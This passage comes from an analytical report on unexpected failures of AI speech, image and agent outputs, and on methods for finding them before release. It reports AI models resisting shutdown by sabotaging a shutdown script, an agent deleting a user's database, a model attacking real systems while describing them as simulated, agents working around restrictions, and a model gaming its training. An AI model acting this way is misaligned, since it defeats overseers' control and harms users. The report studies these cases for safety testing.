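GPT-4o may instead have been copying fictional robots. Films and comics are full of machines that fight their makers or beg not to be switched off, while few show a robot calmly accepting an update. A comic also needs some conflict to be interesting, unlike a direct answer to a question. This explanation seems more likely because it requires only what image models are already known to do, but the comics alone can't rule out the first explanation.

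A better comparison would use the story form for both image and text output. Researchers could ask GPT-4o for drawn comics and written comic scripts, some about itself and some about an invented robot assistant. If 60% of the drawn comics showed resistance whether they were about GPT-4o or the invented robot, robot fiction would be enough to explain the result. If the figures were 60% for comics about GPT-4o and 20% for those about the robot, something about how GPT-4o represents itself would matter. If the written scripts showed as much resistance as the drawn comics, the cause would be the story form rather than the image output.

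Even a difference of 60% to 20% would be ambiguous, because the internet also contains many cartoons about ChatGPT. A stronger experiment would give a model a disposition that no film robot has. Researchers could train an open unified model to welcome changes to its goals, check that its comics show this, and then train it in text to claim that it doesn't care about such changes. If the comics still showed the robot welcoming changes, that would show that images can reveal a disposition that text training has hidden. If they showed robots fighting engineers, that would show that the comics reflect fiction instead. The check before the second round of training is essential, because a preference taught in text might never have affected the images.

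Written answers are also an unreliable standard for judging the comics. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), nine models' descriptions of themselves were unrelated or opposed to human ratings of them on every trait except verbosity. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found political leanings in both ChatGPT's text and its images, but their strength and direction varied by theme, so pictures are not always more opinionated in the same direction.

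### Similar tests for speech and actions

The closest test in speech is whether a model admits to being an AI. *RealityTest* (2026) collected 3,152 questions from people who imagined being unsure whether they were talking to a machine. When asked directly, the four models tested in both speech and text disclosed that they were AI 1 to 10 percentage points less often in speech. Wording could explain a difference of that size, because the spoken and written questions differed and a question's wording affected the answers more than the choice of model did. The test also concerns honesty about a plain fact, while the comics concern wishes that GPT-4o may not have.

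For actions, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decision an agent states with the action it then takes. The two conflicted in only 0.7% of cases for one model and 1.8% for another. A cruder method had put the rates at 26.4% and 22.0%, mostly because it counted options the agent had only considered as its decision. Agents may still fail to act on information they represent. In simple grid worlds, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that agents often represented the situation more reliably than their behavior suggested.

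An agent that announces an action just before taking it has little chance to contradict itself. For agents, the equivalent of the comics would be to ask a model in a chat how it would respond to being shut down, and then shut it down in the middle of a task. In 2025, Palisade Research tested only the shutdown and reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged the script meant to turn them off. Asking the same models about shutdown beforehand, in a separate conversation, would show whether their answers match their actions.

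## Whether earlier research and written policies foresaw the failures

Voice mimicry, stray sounds, loops in which a model picks up its own speech, a voice generated from a photograph and unintended actions by agents all surprised somebody, but each had a published precedent, in one case more than 30 years old. Written rules covered these failures less consistently. Some were in place before the failure but did not prevent it, and those about speech still deal mainly with people who copy other people's voices.

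### Warnings about people who copy voices

Researchers developing voice imitation knew that people could abuse it. In 2018, a Google team whose system could imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio mentioned impersonation without consent as a possible misuse. Borsos and colleagues raised the same danger in *AudioLM* in September 2022, as did the developers of VALL-E in January 2023. These warnings concerned people who choose to copy someone's voice. An assistant that unexpectedly starts speaking in its user's voice is a different problem, although *AudioLM* had already demonstrated the ability this requires.

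Even warnings about misuse were rare. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) reviewed 171 papers published between February 2018 and February 2023. About 65% mentioned a possible benefit to society, but only 16 papers discussed any harm. The harms included fraud, deepfakes and copyright infringement, which normally result from a person's deliberate misuse of a model.

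OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, addresses possible misuse of Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. Companies that tested it had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also recommended a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

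The statement does not mention that a model might copy its user's voice unprompted. Voice Engine, a separate synthesizer, could hardly have done this, but GPT-4o could, and red teamers had been testing it since early March. A no-go list would not have prevented this, because an ordinary user's voice would not be on it.

A list of permitted voices works much better, since it excludes every unapproved voice. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it promised such a limit, which rules out voice mimicry without mentioning it. It repeated the promise on 7 June in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), which added that red teamers were looking for "both known and unforeseen risks".

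It is unclear whether this was foresight. By May, testers had been talking to GPT-4o for two months and might already have heard it copy someone's voice. In the system card, OpenAI separates risks identified in advance from those that red teamers discovered, but does not say which group mimicry belonged to. It reports that it observed the behavior "during testing", which suggests that the behavior was discovered rather than foreseen.

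### Two lists of harms from synthetic speech

Taxonomies of harm should be a good place to look for predictions, because they aim to be complete. *Not My Voice!*, from February 2024, draws on 35 incidents between 2019 and 2023. It traces each harm to a person or company that created or deployed a speech generator, with or without bad intentions, so it can include accidents. But it defines impersonation as pretending to be a specific person "for entertainment or fraud", which doesn't cover a model that continues in the wrong voice by accident. The taxonomy also lists no specific harms under its category for people who interact with a speech generator.

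The researchers also set out ten tasks, including speech synthesis, voice cloning and translation. They write voice cloning roughly as

text + speech sample from person i → speech in the voice of person i

Someone has to supply the voice sample on purpose. The ten tasks do not include conversation, where the user's question can act as an accidental sample. This omission is understandable because the researchers worked from incidents, and OpenAI did not begin to release GPT-4o's voice mode until the summer of 2024.

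That excuse is weaker for the second taxonomy, which appeared in April 2026, 20 months after OpenAI described voice mimicry. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) draws on 569 incidents from public databases, 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports from 187 people. The middle of its three levels of risk has 22 categories, from fraud in job interviews to the loss of voice actors' work, but none of their definitions describes a system that imitates its own user unprompted.

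The researchers' search method may explain part of this. They looked for incidents by combining the words "voice", "audio" and "speech" with "clone", "deepfake" and "generation", which would probably have missed a complaint that ChatGPT "suddenly sounded like me". More than half of the people who sent in reports were voice actors, who have good reason to worry about companies copying them but little reason to mention a chatbot glitch. The taxonomy is good evidence of what these people fear, but a failure missing from it may still have been known.

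### Older precedents for sounds, echoes and faces

In 2016, DeepMind noticed that its speech model WaveNet reproduced breathing, mouth movements and the acoustics of its training recordings. In April 2023, Suno released Bark, which could also generate music and background noise, and warned users that Bark's output might depart from the text in unexpected ways. *Not My Voice!* notes that a speech generator's output can include music or noise, but treats this as a feature. OpenAI came closest to a prediction when it published a warning about noises and sound effects that transcripts miss, ten months before it acknowledged the stray sounds in ChatGPT.

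The echo problem behind the loop in Gemini Live is decades old. Engineers at Bell Labs published an adaptive echo canceller for long-distance telephone lines in 1967, and by 1993 an international standard covered devices that suppress echo in hands-free phones. Echo on those phones was only unpleasant, because they did not interpret speech. In 2022, *Alexa versus Alexa* described a deliberate attack that made Amazon's Echo speakers carry out commands they were playing themselves, which showed that a smart speaker could mistake its own output for a user's request.

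The voice that Seedance 2.0 gave Pan Tianhong has two partial precedents. *Face2Speech* (2020) presented a system that predicts a voice to suit a photographed face, though not necessarily the person's real voice. In January 2023, other researchers got image generators to reproduce near-copies of training photographs, including some of real people they had named in the prompt. If Seedance had learned Pan's voice from his videos, it combined the two by reproducing a memorized voice when given a face as the prompt, which seems to have been new.

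### A deleted disk in 1994 and a broken vase in 2016

Unintended actions have the clearest precedent in earlier research. In 1994, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni imagined a software agent that is told to reduce disk usage below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. They proposed letting users specify what an agent must not disturb and what it must restore when it finishes. OpenAI has tested GPT-5.5 for very similar behavior, checking whether it preserves a user's work and undoes its own changes.

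*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the problem widely known with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this is the fastest way across the room. Nobody told the robot to value the vase. One remedy it discusses is a penalty for side effects:

score = reward for the task − λ × change to the surroundings

The number λ sets how much side effects matter. The change is hard to define. Replit's deletion of a database is a large change by almost any measure, but the false police tip added a few sentences to a website, and most automatic measures would give it a tiny penalty. The idea therefore fits the deletion much better than the tip.

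The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, and another author, John Schulman, helped found OpenAI, so neither company can plausibly say it had never considered side effects. But quite possibly nobody at Anthropic pictured a model filling in a form about a murder.

The table compares the five cases. The second column gives a date by which someone had described each behavior or something close to it, though earlier descriptions may exist for any of them.

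| Failure | Precedent | Case | Earliest relevant rule | How it was unanticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice mimicry | *AudioLM*, September 2022 | GPT-4o in testing, March to June 2024 | Preset voices only, May 2024; OpenAI named the fault in August 2024 | No policy named it at first, and perhaps nobody had predicted it in an assistant |
| Stray sounds | WaveNet, 2016; Bark, April 2023 | ChatGPT, acknowledged June 2025 | Filters against music, August 2024, to protect copyright | No policy named it as a fault in its own right |
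| Self-hearing loop | *Alexa versus Alexa*, 2022 | Gemini Live, 2026 | Telephone standard on echo, 1993; none known for assistants | No known policy for assistants named it |
| Voice from a face | *Face2Speech*, 2020; memorized photographs, 2023 | Seedance 2.0, February 2026 | Chinese rules on edited faces and voices, January 2023 | Probably no test looked for it |
| Unintended actions | Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Operator's purchase, February 2025 | Operator's promise to ask first, January 2025 | In none of the four senses as a general problem, though some details were new |

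The last column does not record whether the developer predicted the behavior, because outsiders can rarely establish that. The entry for Seedance is a guess for a similar reason.

The Chinese rules cover the right subject but miss this failure. They require companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices to remind users to get consent from the person concerned. Pan was both the user and the person concerned. He had consented to the use of his face, but nobody had asked him about his voice because it had not been uploaded.

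### What OpenAI's Model Spec says about voices and actions

OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 8 May 2024, five days before it announced GPT-4o. Its rules cover subjects such as dangerous information, privacy, creators' rights and sexual content, and its default behaviors include asking clarifying questions. Like the moderation categories of 2022, most of these rules concern what a reply says.

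OpenAI published the second version of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025, six months after the GPT-4o system card. OpenAI said this version fully covered the reasons a model should refuse a request. Those reasons can't apply when a model mimics a user's voice unprompted, because there is no request to refuse. The announcement mentions voice conversation under style, next to bullet points and code, and the guidance on voice deals with matters such as accents and interruptions.

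Rules on actions developed faster. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 12 September 2025 added the principles that agents should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, and should minimize and disclose irreversible side effects. The update came two months after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, though OpenAI linked the change to the release of its own agent. The notes on later updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, cover topics including mental health, teenagers and unsupported premises. None of the four notes mentions voice, although OpenAI released GPT-Live a month before the last one.

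The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes an example similar to the problem Weld and Etzioni described, in which a user asks for help cleaning up a desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. Its definition of a conversation also comes close to ruling out voice mimicry, since the model is "only designed to play one participant", the assistant. But the application labels each message with a role and the model supplies the content, so a reply in the user's voice would still be recorded as a message from the assistant.

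Loops fit these definitions even less well. The assistant's earlier messages have no authority over what it does next, but when an echo of them arrives as user input, the model's own words gain the authority of a user's instruction. Read literally, the document also gives no authority to any audio in a user's message, which can't be what OpenAI intends for a product that people control by speaking.

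In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published 596 test prompts for 225 clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The prompts are all text, so outsiders can't yet use them to check whether the rules on side effects work. OpenAI tests images and agents internally and plans to add those tests to the public set.

### Anthropic's constitution and the law

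Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from May 2023, was a list of principles for choosing the better of two written replies. The January 2026 version is far longer and covers agents directly. Under it, Claude should be careful before destructive actions and should report that it can't complete a task rather than get around a safeguard. Claude should also avoid concluding too readily that a situation is unreal.

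The new version of Anthropic's constitution gave a fairly exact description of failures that happened months later in the same year. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated in its reasoning, and other Claude models worked around restrictions on public websites. The constitution may have had less influence on the false police tip, because Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, before it published the new version.

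The EU's AI Act, adopted on 13 June 2024, treats a model's output modalities as a sign of its power. Annex XIII lists them among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, along with input modalities, number of parameters, training compute, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. A new kind of output can therefore help bring a model under stricter duties to test for risks and report serious incidents. The annex leaves it to the developer to identify the failures that output might cause.

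Other laws name a particular output, which makes them easier to apply but more likely to become outdated. Texas passed its Responsible AI Governance Act in 2025, a year after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice. The law prohibits certain systems that impersonate a child in sexual conversations, but only in text, so it does not cover spoken conversations, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps covered images from the start, but it came late. The amendment containing the ban took effect on 27 July 2026, about half a year after the wave of sexualized pictures from Grok (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The ban itself has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). Lawmakers had warning of the problem, since the DeepNude app had been in the news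 seven years earlier.

### Why a precedent does not prove negligence

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to ignore it. Anyone who searches old papers for voice mimicry after hearing GPT-4o's recording is prone to the same bias.

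Searching for earlier warnings about five known failures also measures only something like recall, the share of failures that someone had described. A developer deciding what to test needs precision, the share of warnings that come true. If researchers had described a hypothetical 500 ways a new output could go wrong by 2024, and only these five happened, recall would be perfect but precision would be 1%.

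Some of the harms that researchers and developers warned about were not observed, at least for a while. *Not My Voice!* lists stereotyping, erasure and homogenization as harms to people whom speech generators exclude, but found no incidents of any of them. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and nine months later it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Such cases are hard to count, because a warning may have prevented the harm it described. If nobody used Voice Engine for a large fraud in 2024, one reason may be that OpenAI gave so few people access to it.

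Barnett's figures weaken the hindsight objection for speech. If only 16 of 171 papers discussed any harm, developers of audio models had few warnings to sort through and could have read them all in a few days. The bigger problem was that the warnings were about fraudsters misusing the models rather than unexpected behavior by the models themselves.

A precedent is a stronger reason to blame a developer when it closely resembles the product and testing would have been easy. Google had sold smart speakers for almost ten years before the Gemini Live loop, and all of them had to handle their own sound. Playing Gemini at full volume on each supported device would have been an obvious test. The case against ByteDance is weaker because, if Seedance learned Pan's voice from his videos, an employee who had never published a video could have uploaded many selfies without hearing their own voice.

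## Methods for finding a new output's failures before release

ByteDance would have been more likely to discover that Seedance could produce a real person's voice from a photograph if someone had first asked whose voices the model might already be able to imitate, because famous people are the obvious ones to try. Such questions take almost no effort, and a developer can ask them before there is a working model. Once the model works, the developer can explore it, test it, restrict it, release it gradually and tell others what went wrong.

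### Listing what could go wrong

A developer can start by asking what the new output carries that text doesn't, who besides the user it could affect, and whether anyone can undo the effect. Speech, for example, carries a speaker's identity, accent, tone and rhythm, along with any background sounds. People nearby can also hear it, and no one can undo that.

Chemical plants and similar industries have used a more systematic method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), since the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts it to systems that contain machine learning. Analysts divide a system into functions, list each function's attributes, and combine every attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "other than" and "early". Each combination suggests a possible departure from the design.

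For a voice assistant, combining the guide word "other than" with the attribute "speaker" gives a reply in someone else's voice, and combining "as well as" with "sound" gives speech with a jingle. Anyone who knows what happened to GPT-4o and ChatGPT can easily pick out these two combinations. But six attributes and eight guide words give 48 combinations, and considering each in ten settings, such as a car or a crowded kitchen, gives 480 cases. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion and notes that the results depend greatly on the analysts.

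In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts list everyone with a stake in the system and what each of them values and could lose, then diagram who or what controls each part. They look for control actions that would cause harm if taken, omitted or done at the wrong time. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and emails colleagues the reason. The calendar and the email tool both work properly, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

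The most detailed published trial on a generative product is *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). They applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to text-to-image products, after interviewing eight people who develop or evaluate such products and holding workshops with 15 artists. They found more than 50 possible failures and hazards without knowing the details of any model. Some were new as far as they knew. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words that only some social groups use. Using STPA, they also found failures between teams, such as safety staff sending their filtering requirements too late.

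Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so all six took 60 to 72 hours, plus the interviews and workshops. That is not much time, but a list of plausible failures is not evidence that any of them will happen. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not occurred. A developer could test the method by giving two teams the same unreleased product, providing guide words to only one team, and comparing both lists with the faults that users report over the following year.

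FMEA also ranks failures, by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10:

risk priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection can rank the worst failures too low. An irreversible disaster that is very unlikely and easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, while a minor nuisance that scores 3 on every scale gets 27. Developers should therefore review irreversible failures separately.

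Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three more varied systems, including automatic insulin injection, and wrote a guideline for using it on AI. They found that its steps still apply but need adapting, partly because analysts may not know what a model can do. Not knowing what the model can do is usually the main difficulty with a new output.

### Exploring the model before safety training

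Testing an early version of a model, before safety training, gives a better picture of its abilities. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recommend giving testers early versions to discover new risks, but warn that these versions are harder to use and that some findings will be obsolete by release. OpenAI gave ten people an early version of GPT-4o, and began testing GPT-Live before the model had any safety training.

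Developers can run some of these tests without conversing with the model. They can play a speech model three seconds of many different voices and measure how well it continues each one, as Borsos and colleagues did with *AudioLM*. They can also let the model generate sound without a prompt and listen for jingles. With an image model, they can insert the marker that starts a picture, so the model has no chance to refuse. These tests take some computing time and a few people's attention.

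Experiments on text models suggest that safety training can make harmful answers rare enough for a small test to miss, without eliminating them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests. When the researchers took only one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

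Some of that increase may come from errors by the program that judged the answers. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the program errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Early exploration cannot reveal faults that later training introduces. Google's tuning for variety caused Gemini's historically inaccurate images, so a version without that tuning would presumably have drawn Vikings more accurately. Agents rewarded in training for finishing tasks may likewise learn to work around restrictions. Developers therefore have to repeat some of the exploration on the finished model.

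### Turning a red teamer's surprise into a test

In open-ended red teaming, the developer gives testers few instructions and lets them follow whatever seems odd. Ahmad and colleagues list GPT-4o's voice mimicry among the novel risks that red teaming uncovered, which makes it more likely that OpenAI had not predicted it. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found that they could get past defenses against sexual images with "visual synonyms", which are words for innocent things that look like forbidden things.

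The developer then has to decide whether an existing policy covers the finding. If none does, it can write one or change its description of how the model should behave. Voice mimicry was related to OpenAI's concerns about fraud, but Ahmad and colleagues explain that the assistant was simply supposed to keep its preset voice. That definition made the fault measurable, because any other voice counted as a failure whether or not it could deceive someone.

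For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used the red teamers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passed requests to the image generator had refused the harmful prompts or rewritten them sufficiently. The seed for a speech test has to include more than words. If a cough seems to trigger mimicry, the developer needs the recording, the device and the preceding conversation. It can then generate 1,000 replies with the cough and 1,000 without it. If the model mimics the user in 12 replies with the cough and none without, the cough is very probably part of the cause.

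Red teaming is expensive. Ahmad and colleagues also mention psychological harm to testers who spend their days with disturbing material, and findings that no longer apply after the model changes. Even a large team will probably miss rare failures and those that take weeks of use to develop.

### Tests built for the output

Testers should begin a speech test with recordings that include silence, coughing and people talking over each other, and they should score the sound of the reply. After a test of actions, they should inspect the files and accounts, because an agent's own report may be false. Reading written tests aloud is still an easy way to check refusals, but it leaves out most of these conditions.

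Testing a full-duplex model also requires a conversation partner, and human testers are slow and expensive. Simulated users are cheaper but may behave differently. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a simulator of customer conversations correctly identified the best and worst of several versions of an agent. But the simulated customers were much wordier than real ones. They used 50 words or fewer in only 22.4% of conversations, compared with 89.0% for real customers. OpenAI linked some of GPT-4o's mimicry to very short messages, so testing with wordy simulated users could make this fault look rarer than it is.

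Developers can also replay real conversations, as OpenAI did to estimate GPT-5.5's everyday failure rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked such predictions against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's text models. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts also cover, replays were right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Replays would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new way in which GPT-5.1 gamed its training, before that model came out.

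The predicted rates were less reliable for some faults. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay setup and the real product, particularly in how tools behaved.

Developers can't test a new output by replaying past use of it, because there hasn't been any. The developer of a first speech model could have old text chats read aloud, but the recordings would lack the coughs and other noises of real conversation. Developers will have realistic recordings for testing the second version only after people have used the first.

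### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a failure occurs in a share p of conversations and that a developer tests n of them. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at the usual 95% confidence level, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows the results of applying it to a product with a million conversations a day.

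| Conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But a developer needs three million test conversations without a failure to promise no more than one failure a day, and few developers will run that many before release.

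The rule also assumes that the tested conversations are independent and resemble real use. If 1% of real conversations take place in cars, a representative sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. A failure that happens only in cars could affect one car conversation in ten without appearing in the test. Thirty testers who each hold 100 conversations provide less information than 3,000 people who hold one each, since each tester has one voice and probably one phone. Medicine has the same problem with side effects, and when a study reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long.

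There are ways to measure rare failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its hidden states, so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the exaggeration:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the real and unsafe versions, respectively, give that answer. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 100 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as a hundredth. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

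In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolate from the pattern among the riskiest requests to forecast how risky the worst request in a much larger set will be. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method works only if the test requests resemble the later ones.

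Both methods are useful for a failure that someone has already defined. To make a speech model mimic users more often, a developer must know about mimicry and be able to recognize it.

### Whether an automated judge can listen

Listening to three million three-minute conversations takes 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. A developer that needs that many conversations will have to automate most of the listening.

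In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that accept audio notice when a speaker's voice changes. They took 606 English dialogues in which one person speaks five times and made three versions of each. One was unchanged, and the other two each had a turn converted, one to a voice of the opposite gender and the other to a similar voice. Twelve models then judged whether the same person was speaking throughout. The researchers also tested voice-comparison programs, including WavLM, which Kyutai used for Moshi. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments for four of these models and programs.

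| Judge | Unchanged | Opposite gender | Similar voice | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9 | 71.6 | 39.3 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4 | 45.5 | 12.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o (audio) | 72.9 | 32.8 | 29.5 | 52.0 |
| WavLM, comparing pairs of turns | 91.8 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 64.9 |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to unchanged and changed dialogues, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the twelve models, but it missed most of the similar voices and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the unchanged dialogues.

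A judge that misses failures weakens the rule of three. If it catches a share s of them, and people confirm that all its alarms are false, the upper bound rises from 3/n to

3 / (n × s)

With 3,000 conversations and Gemini's 39.3% for similar voices, the bound becomes about one failure in 390 conversations, or roughly 2,500 failures a day at a million conversations a day. People would also have to listen to nearly 800 false alarms.

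Most of the judges did worse when they were also given a transcript of what the other people in the dialogue said. GPT-4o, for example, caught 32.8% of gender changes without the transcript and 6.3% with it. Most of the models seem to have relied on the written dialogue, which still made sense, instead of the sound. A developer should therefore be wary of giving a voice judge the transcript, even though it looks helpful.

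The judges did much better at choosing between voices. Given three recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the one whose voice was closest to the speaker's 81.5% of the time, and the best voice-comparison programs did so 99.2% of the time. A developer can therefore look for mimicry by checking whether a reply sounds more like the user's voice than the preset one, as Kyutai did with Moshi. This check misses a switch to a third voice.

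The perfect recall of OpenAI's classifier doesn't contradict these results, because checking speech against a known preset voice is an easier task. The models tested in *SpeakerSleuth* date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may judge speech more accurately. But a developer should test a judge on known failures before treating a lack of flagged failures as evidence that there are none.

### Permitting a short list

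A developer can also restrict the output without finding the failure first. OpenAI, for example, allows only preset voices, which rules out a user's voice and any other unapproved voice.

Such a list should contain only what is right for the conversation at hand. Suppose that a classifier has a 0.1% chance of confusing a random user's voice with any one approved voice. (This number is invented, and it treats the chances as independent.) If the product accepts any of k approved voices, the probability that the user's voice passes is

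1 − 0.999ᵏ

Suppose a voice check has a 0.1% chance of mistaking an unauthorized voice for any one approved voice. If these errors are independent, checking against every approved voice gives a 0.9% chance of missing the unauthorized voice with nine approved voices and an 86% chance with 2,000. A company with a large catalog therefore needs to check each reply against only the voice the user chose, as OpenAI does.

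Short lists of approved outputs also work for actions, since a developer can restrict an agent to certain websites, folders or commands. They work badly for pictures and sentences, because a product that could draw only approved pictures would be of little use. Such lists usually remove some functions and cause false alarms. They also can't stop failures that involve only approved items, such as an approved voice screaming or an agent submitting a false statement on an approved website.

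### Releasing in stages

OpenAI released GPT-4o's text output in May 2024, began a limited test of its voice output that summer and added image output in March 2025. Releasing the outputs separately gave the company more time to test each one, and a fault in the voice did not have to delay the text.

Starting with a small release limits the harm, but the developer will learn little by waiting for complaints. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 20,000 and users report one case in ten. A two-week trial with 10,000 conversations a day would contain seven failures on average but produce only 0.7 reports, so there is about a 50% chance that nobody reports the fault. If the release then grew to a million conversations a day, the fault would occur 50 times a day. The developer would have a much better chance of finding it by checking the trial's recordings, with users' permission.

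The people in the trial also need to resemble later users. A trial limited to new phones would reveal little about how Gemini Live behaves on an old smart speaker, and a two-week trial is too short to show whether people become dependent on a voice.

Before each stage of a release, a developer should decide what results would stop the next one. In 2025, OpenAI extended its ChatGPT voice upgrade from paying users to free users without announcing a fix for the upgrade's stray sounds. OpenAI may have judged the sounds too rare to matter, but outsiders can't tell whether any result would have delayed the wider release.

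### Telling other developers

OpenAI published a recording of GPT-4o's mimicry in August 2024, after which any developer of a speech model could test for the same fault. Kyutai published its measurements of Moshi's voice later that year, though it may have planned them independently. Publishing such a report does its author little harm beyond embarrassment and can save other companies months of searching.

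A useful report describes the trigger, the setting, how the developer noticed the failure and what fixed it. It also gives the number of conversations the developer examined, because readers can't calculate the failure rate from the number of failures alone. Drug regulators have learned this from doctors' and patients' reports of side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using such reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

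Ahmad and colleagues point out that publishing a way around a model's safeguards can help attackers. Publishing spontaneous failures carries less of this risk. A fraudster who learns that coughing sometimes makes an assistant copy its user's voice gains very little, since voice-cloning software is already available. However, published reports can't help the first company to release a new kind of output, and competing companies may not want to publicize their models' faults.

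### An avatar that can use the computer

A hypothetical company plans to sell a video avatar with a face and a voice. The avatar listens while it talks, sees the user's screen and can operate the mouse and keyboard. As in GPT-Live, the network that speaks passes harder work to a separate model. In the avatar, that separate model controls the computer.

An STPA diagram of this product would include the user, the speaking network, the model that controls the computer and the software that carries out its clicks. The interesting failures are in the connections between these parts. For example, only the speaking network receives the user's spoken "stop", so something has to pass it on. The computer can also play recordings and show faces, so the avatar receives voices and faces that belong to neither the user nor the company.

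| Possible failure | How it could happen | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The avatar obeys its own voice | It reads an email aloud, and the microphone picks up "delete this folder" | Have it read documents that contain commands through loudspeakers at full volume |
| It takes a murmur for consent | The user says "mhmm" while it asks about a payment | Play murmurs, coughs and television voices just after it asks |
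| Its speech stops but the mouse doesn't | "Stop" never reaches the model that controls the computer | Say "stop" at random moments and count later clicks |
| It takes on a stranger's face or voice | A video is playing on the computer | Play videos of 20 people and compare the avatar with each of them |
| It reveals a secret to a meeting | A private message appears during a video call | Show invented medical messages and record what other participants hear |
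| It refuses aloud but acts anyway | Different networks produce the words and the clicks | Compare every spoken refusal with the record of actions |
| It breaks down while in control | The user asks it to repeat a word, as people did with Emma | Request 100 repetitions during a task and check the files afterward |

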